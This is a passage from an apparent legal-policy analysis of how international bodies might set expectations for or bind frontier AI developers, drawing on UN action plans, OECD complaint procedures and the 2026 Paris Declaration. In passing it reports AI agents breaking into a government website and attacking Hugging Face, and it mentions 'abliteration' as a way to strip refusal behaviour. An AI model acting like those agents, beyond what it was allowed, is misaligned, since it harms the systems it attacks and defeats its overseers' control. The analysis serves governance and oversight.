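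An action plan is a signed commitment with concrete steps and deadlines. A government's army, for example, might agree to ban child recruitment by military order, release the children in its ranks, check the ages of recruits and let UN staff into its camps at any time. The UN removes the party from the list after verifying that it has carried out all the steps.

In five resolutions on children and armed conflict, adopted from 2004 to 2012, the Council declares that it does not "prejudge the legal status of the non-State parties involved", in a clause quoted by Watchlist, a network of non-governmental organisations. The UN adds that talks on an action plan do "not constitute recognition" of an armed force. Governments are not parties to the talks or to the plan that an armed group signs. But according to Watchlist's *The 1612 Monitoring and Reporting Mechanism*, the UN does not go ahead with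 a group if the government formally denies the UN the access it needs.

The UN counts 38 plans, 27 with armed groups and 11 with government forces, the latest from June 2024. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites a more recent UN report that gives a total of more than 40. Twelve parties have complied fully and left the list. According to the UN's list of signatories, nine of these were armed groups and three were government forces, which is about a third of the plans with armed groups and just over a quarter of those with government forces. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that an entity is more likely to keep its commitments if it belongs to a State.

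It is harder to tell how much of the compliance was due to the plans. Five of the nine armed groups were in Côte d'Ivoire. Nepal's Maoists signed their plan in 2009, three years after making peace with the government, and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines left the list in 2017, three years after a peace agreement. A group that has stopped fighting has less use for child soldiers anyway. The UN reports that armed forces and groups have released more than 220,000 children since the UN began this work in 1996, but many of these releases may have had other causes.

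Leaving the list does not guarantee good conduct either. The UN had listed Yemen's armed forces for child recruitment and removed them in 2022, but its latest report attributes 135 cases of child recruitment and use to them and their affiliates (Watchlist, 2026). According to AP's *UN reports record violations of children in conflict* (2026), that report names 67 armed groups and the forces of eight governments, and describes a record number of violations in 2025. Government forces were the main perpetrators for the first time.

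Geneva Call, a Swiss non-governmental organisation founded in 2000, gets similar promises without a UN mandate. An armed group signs a "Deed of Commitment" on a single subject, such as landmines, child soldiers or sexual violence. The ICRC treats these deeds, like the UN's action plans, as ways for a group to state expressly that it will respect humanitarian law. More than 50 groups have signed the oldest deed, which bans anti-personnel mines and includes a clause on legal status modelled on Article 3. Signatories agree to report on their conduct and admit monitors, so much of what outsiders know about compliance comes from the groups themselves and from Geneva Call, which has an interest in the deeds' success.

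### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

Addressing AI developers raises fewer concerns about status than addressing armed groups. An armed group may want to become the government, and a signing ceremony can help it look like one. OpenAI is already a lawful company and does not claim to be a government. The United States would lose none of its authority over OpenAI if the General Assembly asked the company to report accidents. If States can bind armed groups without recognising them, they can tell a company what they expect of it without changing its status.

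The comparison is a weaker guide to whether developers would comply. Armed groups that sign plans often want legitimacy, and removal from a UN list gives them some. Developers mainly want customers, investors and permission to sell in foreign markets. A public list of developers that ignored an expectation would therefore matter most if large buyers or regulators used it, for example by refusing to buy from the companies listed.

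Armed groups also have no regulator, whereas a developer has a home State and can answer any international request by saying that it complies with national law. The UN can negotiate a plan directly with rebels partly because nobody else can supervise them. If the UN negotiated with a developer, it would be asking for something that the home State could require and enforce by statute.

The largest difference is that international law already requires a militia to release children, whether or not it signs a promise to do so, but does not require an AI developer to report a dangerous incident. A developer that promises to report such incidents and fails to do so risks only a loss of trust or a claim under any contract it has signed, unless national law requires the report.

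Monitoring would also be difficult because there is no agreement on what counts as losing control of an AI system, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's own servers. By contrast, the Council has agreed on six kinds of violation, and UN staff can often establish whether a soldier is fifteen. An international body would have to define a loss-of-control incident before it could fairly list anyone for failing to report one.

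### What UN bodies have asked of developers so far

The General Assembly has already addressed AI companies in this way. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, it called on technology companies and developers to work on solutions to harms from AI-generated content, including safeguards in model training. This gave the companies no new status. But the passage was about harms such as hate speech and discrimination, and it did not set up an incident reporting system.

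The Security Council has been more hesitant. In a joint statement on AI and international security in December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece urged UN members and other stakeholders to work together on emerging risks, but took no position on how to govern AI. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the careful language to divisions among States over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

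Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) recommends that the Council deal with the subject more regularly. Its main proposals are an informal expert group, a voluntary commitments initiative to keep attention on the issue, and a working group of governments and other stakeholders to share information. These would bring companies closer to the Council's work, but they fall far short of the kind of demand the Council made of the Kosovo Albanian leadership.

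### One expectation in three wordings

A request to report serious loss-of-control incidents shows how much depends on the drafting. The wording below is the author's own illustration and comes from no UN document. In each version, frontier developers would

> report to the Secretary-General, within 72 hours of discovery, any incident in which an AI system acted outside its developer's control and caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm outside the company.

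Two savings clauses are possible. A status clause would read: "Nothing in this resolution affects the legal status of any developer or gives it rights under international law." A no-duty clause would read: "Nothing in this resolution creates a legal obligation for any developer." The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights contain a no-duty clause.

| Opening words | Effect without a savings clause | Effect of adding a clause |
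|---|---|---|
| "Recommends that frontier developers report…" | No legal duty, whichever body adopts it | Either clause confirms what the verb already implies |
| "Calls upon frontier developers to report…" | No duty if the Assembly adopts it; open to argument if the Council does | A no-duty clause ends the argument |
| "Demands that frontier developers report…" | No duty if the Assembly adopts it; possibly a duty if the Council clearly means to bind developers | A status clause leaves any duty in place; a no-duty clause contradicts the verb |

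The legal effect of a resolution depends as much on the body that adopts it as on the verb it uses. Outside the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, the General Assembly can generally only recommend, so it cannot bind OpenAI or the United States by choosing a stronger word. The Security Council can make binding decisions, so the verbs in its resolutions need closer attention.

"Calls upon" is the most uncertain of the three. In its Namibia opinion, the Court held that States had to obey a paragraph in which the Council had called upon them to avoid certain dealings with South Africa. Yet many governments read the Council's 2015 call on Iran to refrain from work on certain ballistic missiles as a request. If a government cited the Namibia opinion to hold a developer to the text, the developer's lawyers would respond with the Iran example.

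A Security Council demand addressed to AI developers would be stronger if the Council invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it take binding measures against threats to peace. Under the test in the Kosovo opinion, a court would ask whether the Council had meant to bind the developers themselves. Naming them and giving them a specific task and deadline would suggest that it had. The Council could not fine a company, so it would have to order States to act, for example by freezing the company's assets. The United States and China could each veto both the demand and the sanctions.

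Neither clause would stop national judges and legislatures from drawing on the 72-hour deadline, as they can with any soft law.

The stronger verbs also require a better definition of serious harm. It is debatable, for example, whether the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website caused serious harm. Under a recommendation, the company could decide for itself, and its critics could disagree in public. If the same words created a legal duty, the company could fairly complain that it did not know what it had to report.

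A General Assembly call with both clauses is probably the best choice for a first text on the subject. No State can veto it, it leaves little room for claims that it creates new duties or rights, and it can set out what developers should do as clearly as a demand would. But a developer could ignore it without breaking the law.

### Whether repeated address confers status by degrees

Critics can accept all of this for a single resolution and still worry about the cumulative effect of many. If UN bodies address developers every year, meet them to discuss compliance and publish their answers, governments may gradually come to treat them as international actors in their own right. A clause denying any change of status might then no longer be true.

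Governments have long worried about giving armed groups legitimacy, and the status clause has not removed that worry. The ICRC reports that some still deny that a civil war exists on their territory, partly because they think admitting it would legitimize the rebels. They may be right about the political effect. A group whose commander has signed a document with a UN official can show its supporters a photograph of the signing, even if the document says that it does not recognize the group.

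The legal record since 1949 is more reassuring. Armed groups have acquired more duties, through a further treaty in 1977 and through customary law, and international courts have convicted their members of war crimes. But the groups have not gained a general right to fight, and governments can still prosecute their members for rebellion. According to the ICRC, nothing since 1949 has changed the principle that applying humanitarian law to a group does not affect its legal status.

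Where an armed group did rise in status, other events explain the change. The Sudan People's Liberation Army signed an action plan as an armed group in 2009. It became a national army in 2011 because the people of South Sudan voted for independence and other States recognised the result. The General Assembly can also confer participation status expressly, as it did in 1974 when it voted to invite the Palestine Liberation Organization to take part in its work as an observer.

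The Security Council's sanctions provide better evidence for the critics. The Council ordered States to freeze the assets of people and organisations that it linked to al-Qaida, without giving them a hearing. After courts objected, notably the European Court of Justice in the 2008 *Kadi* case, the Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to receive requests for removal from the sanctions list. Private parties thus gained access to an international complaints procedure, but they gained it because the Council had frozen their assets. A text that only states an expectation does not deprive anyone of property or rights.

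Companies are better placed than rebels to exploit an ambiguous text, because they have expensive lawyers and many can already sue States under investment treaties. Suppose a country voted for the reporting text and later banned a model whose developer had reported every incident on time. The developer might argue before an arbitral tribunal that the country had encouraged it to expect market access in return. The argument would be weak, because tribunals usually look for a more specific assurance from the government concerned. Drafters could weaken it further by adding that compliance gives a developer no claim against any State.

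## Non-binding texts that speak to companies

In 2003 a panel of UN experts produced a draft asserting that companies already had human rights duties under international law, and governments shelved it within a year. In 2011 governments unanimously endorsed a text that asked companies for much of the same conduct but disclaimed any new legal obligation. Most of what international bodies now ask of frontier AI developers follows the approach of the 2011 text.

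### The draft Norms of 2003

The UN's first attempt at rules for multinational companies was a code of conduct that governments began negotiating in the 1970s and abandoned in the early 1990s. The next came from the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a panel of 26 independent experts. The panel advised the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were States. David Weissbrodt, an American law professor, led the drafting, and the panel approved the text, known as the draft Norms, in August 2003.

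Under the draft, States kept the primary responsibility for human rights, but every company had an obligation, within its own sphere of activity and influence, to "promote, secure the fulfilment of, respect, ensure respect of and protect" those rights. These verbs closely resemble the ones that human rights treaties use for States. The draft also provided for UN monitoring of companies and for reparation to the people they harmed. The experts had no power to make law, so they presented the draft largely as a restatement of existing law.

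The main international business associations opposed the draft, while Amnesty International and other campaigners supported it. In April 2004 the Commission on Human Rights said that it had never asked for the document and that the document had "no legal standing". It also told the experts not to monitor anyone under it.

The following year Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, appointed the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie to start again. Ruggie reported in 2006 that "doctrinal excesses" had engulfed the Norms. He argued that the experts could not be merely restating existing law if they were also binding companies directly, because existing treaties hardly ever did that. He also objected that they had given companies nearly all of a State's duties and had used only the vague notion of a sphere of influence to separate a company's share from the government's. That notion would be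 even harder to apply to OpenAI, whose products are used by hundreds of millions of people, many of them in countries where it has no office.

### Expected conduct without new law

Ruggie held 47 consultations around the world before he finished the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, endorsed them in June 2011. The 31 principles cover the State's duty to protect people against abuse by companies, the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and remedies for victims.

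Ruggie's UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights use different verbs for duties and expectations. States "must" protect people because treaties already oblige them to, while companies "should" respect human rights, which the commentary describes as "a global standard of expected conduct". Under the introduction, none of the principles should be read as creating new obligations in international law, and according to the commentary, legal liability is largely a matter of national law.

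According to the commentary, however, a company's responsibility exists even if governments are unable or unwilling to meet their own duties. The UN therefore expects the same of an American AI developer whether the president opposes or favours regulation.

The principles are also fairly practical. They ask a company to carry out due diligence, the process of finding and managing the harm it may cause. The company assesses how its business could affect people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its measures work and reports on them. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should help to repair it. For example, a developer might find before release that a model makes it easy to locate a stalking victim, change the model, and then check whether users have found a way round the change.

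Lawmakers and courts have drawn on the principles despite the disclaimer. France made due diligence compulsory for its largest companies in 2017, and the European Union adopted a directive on the subject in 2024, which it has since narrowed. In 2021 a court in The Hague used the Guiding Principles to interpret Shell's duty of care under Dutch law and ordered the company to cut its carbon emissions. The court considered it irrelevant whether Shell had committed itself to the principles, because they had such wide support. An appeal court set the order aside in 2024 but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. A national court may therefore use a non-binding text in a case against a developer that declined to sign it.

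The Guiding Principles cover the dangers of frontier AI only in general terms. An attack with an engineered pathogen would violate the right to life on a huge scale, so it falls within their scope. But they give a developer no guidance on how much risk of such an attack is tolerable, or on which tests would measure it.

### The OECD's complaints procedure

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has had Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises since 1976. In 2011 it added a human rights chapter based on Ruggie's work, and in 2023 it extended the due diligence recommendations to the development, sale and use of technology. More than fifty governments adhere to the Guidelines, including the United States but not China.

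The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to businesses operating in or from their territory. Companies do not sign them, and observance is voluntary. The one binding duty on each government is to set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and deals with complaints about companies. The Contact Points have received more than 600 complaints since 2000.

A trade union, a campaign group, a local community or an individual can complain if they can explain their interest in the matter. The complaint normally goes to the Contact Point of the country where the problem arose. If that country has none, the complaint can go to the one in the company's home country. The Contact Point should take about three months to decide whether the issue is genuine, reasonably substantiated and linked to the company. If it accepts the case, it offers voluntary mediation. It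 then publishes a statement recording any agreement. If there is no agreement, the statement usually includes recommendations. Some Contact Points also decide whether the company has observed the Guidelines, and many later check what it has done.

The results can be substantial when a company cooperates. In 2017 Heineken agreed, with the help of the Dutch Contact Point, to compensate 168 former workers of its Congolese subsidiary.

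Gamma International, a British surveillance company, was less cooperative. In 2013 Privacy International and four other groups complained to the UK Contact Point that Gamma had supplied Bahrain with FinFisher spyware, which the authorities had used against activists. The parties reached no agreement, so the Contact Point examined the complaint itself. It could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it concluded that the company had no human rights policy or due diligence process of the kind the Guidelines recommend, and advised Gamma to adopt them. When it followed up in 2016, it found no progress.

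The British officials could do little about that except publish it. Canada can go somewhat further and stop its trade officials abroad from helping a company that refuses to take part, as it did with the mining company China Gold in 2015.

The Gamma case is a useful guide to what a complaint about a frontier developer could achieve. If an Australian privacy group complained about the OpenAI agent that got into a government website in June 2026, the Australian Contact Point could ask OpenAI how it had assessed the risk and could offer mediation, but it could not demand the agent's logs. Like the British Contact Point in the Gamma case, it might find fault with the company's precautions even if it could not establish what had happened. A complaint handled by the American Contact Point, in the State Department, would have a weaker outcome because that office does not decide whether companies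 have observed the Guidelines. A complaint about DeepSeek would have to concern its business in an adhering country because China has no Contact Point.

In February 2026 the OECD published due diligence guidance for AI that adapts the six steps it already recommended to companies in general. The steps are to build responsible conduct into company policies, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, communicate them and help to provide a remedy. The guidance covers the whole supply chain, from businesses that provide data to those that use the finished system. It is as voluntary as the Guidelines, but gives a complainant something more specific to cite than a general recommendation to behave responsibly.

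### Four ways to address a frontier developer

Governments and companies have written several texts specifically about advanced AI since 2023. These texts cover fairly similar subjects but differ more in who makes the requests and who has agreed to them.

The G7 published a code of conduct in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. The code lists eleven actions that organisations developing advanced AI "should" take, including testing models before release, publishing their capabilities and limitations, and sharing information about incidents. The G7 governments called on developers to follow the code while they worked on more lasting rules, and left each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way. No company signed it. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, under which developers answer a common questionnaire about their practices. About twenty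 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had done so by the middle of that year. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies themselves made the promises. Each promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable and explains what the company would do if a model reached one. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each company sets its own thresholds, but should do so with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". Sixteen companies joined at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later.

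By contrast, the Global Digital Compact comes from the whole UN membership. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in September 2024. Besides the passage on AI-generated content, it calls on technology companies to respect human rights, including through due diligence, which brings the Guiding Principles into a text on digital policy. Companies can endorse the Compact, but they had no vote in the General Assembly. It has the widest coverage of all these texts but gives frontier developers the least detailed instructions.

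Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that 22 political leaders had endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and South Africa. The leaders want developers to adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider creating an institution that would write standards, help check compliance and convene governments once a model passes an agreed level of capability.

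The leaders want the testing to be "mandatory", according to Hindustan Times, although the Call is not binding. Companies can test their own models, but only a legislature or a regulator can require every company to do so. The demand on companies is therefore partly a demand on governments, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, had not endorsed the Call.

| Text | Who makes the request | What developers are to do | Who agreed to it | Follow-up |
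|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 governments | "Should" take eleven actions | The G7; companies choose whether to report | Answers to an OECD questionnaire |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies, of themselves | "Commit" to set and respect risk thresholds | 16 companies at first, later 20 | A published safety framework from each company |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | UN member States | States "call on" them to counter harmful content and respect rights | The General Assembly; others may endorse it | UN review due in 2027 |
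| Call for Control (2026) | 22 political leaders | Test before deployment and admit independent evaluators | The leaders only | A request to explore a UN institution |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | Governments and companies together | "Commit" to some steps and "recognize" or "acknowledge" others | Heads of government and chief executives | A shared public repository; no supervising body |

### The Paris Declaration

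On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. It was the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The meeting ended with a text that governments and companies signed together. France calls it the Paris Call, a name it also used for a 2018 text on cyberspace. The Dutch title, the Paris Declaration, avoids confusion between the two.

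The French presidency presented it as the first text to unite commitments by AI companies to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This overstates its novelty, since companies had already made common commitments in Seoul. It is new in that frontier developers and heads of government signed the same detailed promises about frontier models. Joint signature also has a small precedent in AI ethics, as Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call in 2020 with a Vatican academy, a UN agency and an Italian minister.

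Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the premise that no State, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. It builds explicitly on the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, and sets out three commitments.

The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Policymakers, researchers and developers would support it with shared technical standards and tests focused on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive. Developers could therefore withhold results that would embarrass them as well as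 results that would help someone make a weapon, though the former would be harder to justify.

The second commitment is that each signatory will bear responsibility according to its role, and it contains the duties that apply only to developers. The third concerns information sharing and early warning. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones among companies, among governments or between the two. They will also explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline for reporting an incident and names no recipient for a company's report. A developer that told another company about a loss of control, but no government, could argue that it had complied.

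Governments themselves promise rather little. Their clearest commitment is to offer secure channels through which whistleblowers, including company employees, can report systemic risks without retaliation. ABC Color reported that policymakers had also committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage. In the weaker Government.nl text, they "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to do so, including where harm crosses borders. One stated purpose is to give AI companies legal certainty.

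### What developers alone promised in Paris

Developers' promises also vary in strength. They commit to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, but to support evaluation by qualified independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets outsiders test its models for a few days before release could satisfy this clause without changing its practices.

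Seven weeks earlier, the Call for Control had asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access, with no reported allowance for existing practice. Stubb, Støre and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, supported both texts. They may have accepted the softer wording to get the companies' signatures, or France and the other governments may have preferred it. The public texts do not show which. Either way, a text is likely to contain weaker demands if developers must agree to it than if it is only addressed to them.

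Developers' most concrete promise is to implement "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop a model's operations within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters because an AI agent can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The words "within their control" exclude copies that other people run on their own computers, which developers cannot switch off.

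In Seoul, the companies undertook to define intolerable risks and, if necessary, not to build a model at all. In Paris, they undertook to be able to stop a model, but they did not agree on a level of risk at which they would do so. The ability to stop a model is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. The Paris text is newer and better on what happens inside the laboratory, but a company that signed both should read them together, since the Paris text builds on the Seoul commitments and does not replace them.

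Developers only "acknowledge" a risk from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The text mentions "abliteration", which removes the part of a model's internal workings that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Developers accept that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models for research. That wording allowed companies with very different business models to sign, including Mistral, which releases the weights of many of its models, and Anthropic, which does not release Claude's.

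Finally, developers recognise that their internal governance must include continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities, rigorous attempts to break their own models, and reporting lines that protect their researchers. They are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight. The declaration sets no deadline, so a company could work on such a structure for years without finishing it.

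### Standards that national authorities set or recognise

In one sentence of the second commitment, every signatory promises to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The wording is firm, but what the promise requires depends on what the authorities do.

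This links the declaration to the traditional position. A company's promise to comply with a standard adds little if the standard is already compulsory. The promise could matter more where an authority has recognised a standard without making it law. For example, if Canada's AI safety institute endorsed a particular test for biological risks, Canada could argue that OpenAI had promised in Paris to use it, even though no Canadian statute required the test.

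OpenAI would probably reply that the institute is not a "competent" authority over a model trained in the United States. The declaration does not specify whether "competent" refers to authorities in a company's home State, the State where it sells its product, or both. If it means only the home State, the sentence requires little of OpenAI and Anthropic for now, because the US government has no general safety standards for frontier models and has not signed. The word "national" also causes difficulty in Europe, where the European Commission, not a national regulator, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A literal reading could exclude the Commission, the only authority with such powers over Mistral, though the signatories are very unlikely to have intended that.

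Later texts could remove the doubt by naming the authorities, or by providing that a developer should meet the standards of every State where it offers a model. The second option would give more influence to States that have no frontier developer, but it would also expose developers to conflicting demands, which is presumably why the signatories want common standards.

### Who signed, and who did not

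The official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, and says that the declaration remains open and that the statement "is being updated". The Dutch list, published the next morning, has three more governments and one fewer company.

| | Canadian list, 9 November 2026 | Dutch list, 10 November 2026 |
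|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The three extra governments may have signed overnight, or the Dutch foreign ministry may have listed everyone who attended. The second explanation has some support, because the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly France and those that ABC Color names as taking part. Stanciuc also still counted six on the evening of 10 November. However, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first endorsers. The safest count for those two days is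 the six governments and nine companies that appear on both official lists.

Signatory governments have published different versions of a sentence in the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*. The Élysée's version (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the matters on which participants want immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's version omits the word. States that conclude a treaty, by contrast, fix an authentic text to prevent later disputes over what they agreed.

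The United States and China, the home States of the leading developers, did not sign the Paris Declaration, and nor did Google or Meta, as both Stanciuc and BetaKit reported. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the meeting. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are also missing from both official lists. Of the five American frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed, whereas all five had joined the Seoul commitments. The Chinese companies that joined in Seoul are absent too. The Paris Declaration therefore has fewer of the most important developers than the Seoul commitments, although it also has governments among its signatories.

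Some of the companies that did sign are not obviously the kind of company the developers' clauses address. Synthesia makes video avatars, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that other people have trained. Their signatures show support for the common framework but bring few additional frontier models under the promises on disclosure and shutdown.

The follow-up to the declaration is still undecided. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué gave no timetable and no system of sanctions. It also reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI high on the agenda when the United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, welcomed technical cooperation but stressed that States might supervise models in different ways. Critics have complained that the declaration lacks enforcement.

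### Whether signing together gives a company status

The signatures of Norway and OpenAI on the same text have different legal effects, although listing them together can suggest that they are the same kind of actor. A head of government can bind a State in international law, sometimes by a public statement alone. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had bound itself in this way to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A chief executive can bind a company under national law, but has no comparable power to give it rights or obligations under international law.

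The Paris Declaration, unlike the Guiding Principles, contains no savings clause. It also has no sentence describing it as non-binding, which creates a small risk that it could be read as a binding agreement. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice found that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were a binding agreement because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude such an agreement, but the Court held that his intentions did not matter given the text he had signed.

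A court would probably not reach the same result here. The declaration is open to endorsement by anyone, has no provision on entry into force, and mostly describes work the signatories intend to do. Even if a court found that a clause bound the governments to one another, the companies would not become parties to a treaty. The declaration gives companies no right to bring a claim, attend later meetings or vote.

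Two earlier texts, both of which Macron helped to launch, support this reading. In November 2018 he presented the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of nine principles on matters such as protecting elections from foreign interference. Around 80 States and several hundred companies have endorsed it, and Microsoft has been among its most active supporters. These States and companies jointly reaffirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what States do in cyberspace. Endorsing the Call did not bring Microsoft under the Charter or give companies a place in the UN's talks on cyber security, where any State could object to a non-State applicant. Russia objected to more than two dozen applicants in 2022.

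The Christchurch Call followed the murder of 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in March 2019, which the gunman broadcast live on Facebook. Two months later, Macron and Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, persuaded 17 governments, the European Commission and eight technology companies to make "collective, voluntary commitments" against terrorist content online. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Twitter joined in 2019, but the US government did not join until 2021, under a different president. OpenAI and Anthropic became supporters in 2023, so they had already joined a text alongside governments before the Paris Declaration.

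The Christchurch Call led to more cooperation than most such texts. Companies and governments built a joint procedure for responding when a gunman broadcasts an attack, and a forum that the companies had set up to share data on terrorist material became an independent organisation. By taking part in this work, the companies gained influence over how governments handled the problem and met regularly with heads of government. But their participation did not make Facebook an international legal person or give it standing before an international court.

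The Christchurch text is also laid out more clearly, with separate lists of what governments promise, what online services promise and what they promise together. The Paris Declaration separates these only in part, and its use of "we" sometimes leaves unclear who is responsible for what. When "we" commit to ensure strict compliance with safety standards, governments are presumably promising to supervise and developers to comply, but each can blame the other if a model fails a test.

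Co-signing a text changes a developer's position in one respect, because the developer can no longer say that it never agreed to the text. OpenAI could say this about the Call for Control but not about the Paris text, which its chief executive accepted. A regulator, customer or judge can now quote that text as a standard for what a careful developer does. OpenAI gained no right in exchange, but it did gain the prestige of appearing beside heads of government and probably some say in the wording.

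Governments that dislike this prestige can still use joint texts. They could list government and company promises separately, as the Christchurch Call does, and add the two savings clauses that the Paris Declaration lacks. They could also issue their expectations alone and let companies accept them afterwards, as the G7 did with the Hiroshima code and its questionnaire. A developer would then have less opportunity to soften the request but would still have to decide publicly whether to answer.

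## Binding developers directly by contract or treaty

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter arguing that voluntary commitments by AI companies are not enough. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they also wanted developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

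Others had asked for enforcement before. In 2024, 25 academics called for risk assessments with "enforceable consequences", according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called for international "red lines" for AI with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. A year later, US senator Bernie Sanders said, "we need binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry."

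### Why an expectation may be too weak

Expectations are weakest when meeting them is expensive. A developer loses little by publishing a safety framework, but it could lose far more by holding back a finished model for three months while a competitor releases one. If it has only stated an intention to wait, nobody can make it do so. A duty on every frontier developer would reduce this loss, because OpenAI could delay a release knowing that Google would have to pay if it skipped the same test.

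A contract can also give outsiders a right to evidence. Under the Paris Declaration, developers support independent evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate". A contract could let inspectors read a developer's logs within a day of an incident, and arbitrators could order the developer to hand over the logs if it refused.

Injured people also need someone to compensate them. In November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, cited OECD figures showing that about 70 percent of large companies in general publicly commit to responsible conduct, but only about 10 percent commit to remedy harm they may do to human rights (ABC Color, *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas*, 2026).

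Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. CNA reports that he has attributed the recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories partly agree, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If anything, this explanation strengthens the case for binding rules on containment, because arbitrators could decide fairly easily whether a company had followed ordinary security practice but would struggle to decide whether it had done enough to prevent a loss of control.

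The body that the scientists want could still work through developers' home States. To bind developers directly, it would need either a contract that each developer signs or a treaty in which States impose duties on developers.

### What a contract does to a company's status

The UN buys trucks, software and food from thousands of companies. A 1946 convention protects it from lawsuits in national courts but requires it to offer another way to settle contract disputes, so its standard terms provide for arbitration. A company that sells the UN trucks can therefore take it to arbitration over an unpaid bill, but this is not generally thought to make the company a subject of international law.

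If a developer agreed by contract with an international body to report incidents, the contract would bind the developer without making it a subject of international law. The dispute clause would probably give the developer limited standing to bring claims before arbitrators, but only against the other party and only about the contract.

When States create a tribunal by treaty and open it to companies, those companies hold a procedural right under international law and, to that extent, have some international personality. Deep-sea mining companies are in this position.

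### Mining contracts for the deep seabed

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no State or company may claim the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. A company that wants to look for metals there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental organisation. It also needs a sponsoring State that is a party to the Convention, normally the State where it is incorporated.

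An exploration contract lasts 15 years. It gives the company the exclusive right to explore its area and gives it priority if it later applies to mine there. In exchange, the company pays fees, reports every year, collects data on the marine environment and admits inspectors.

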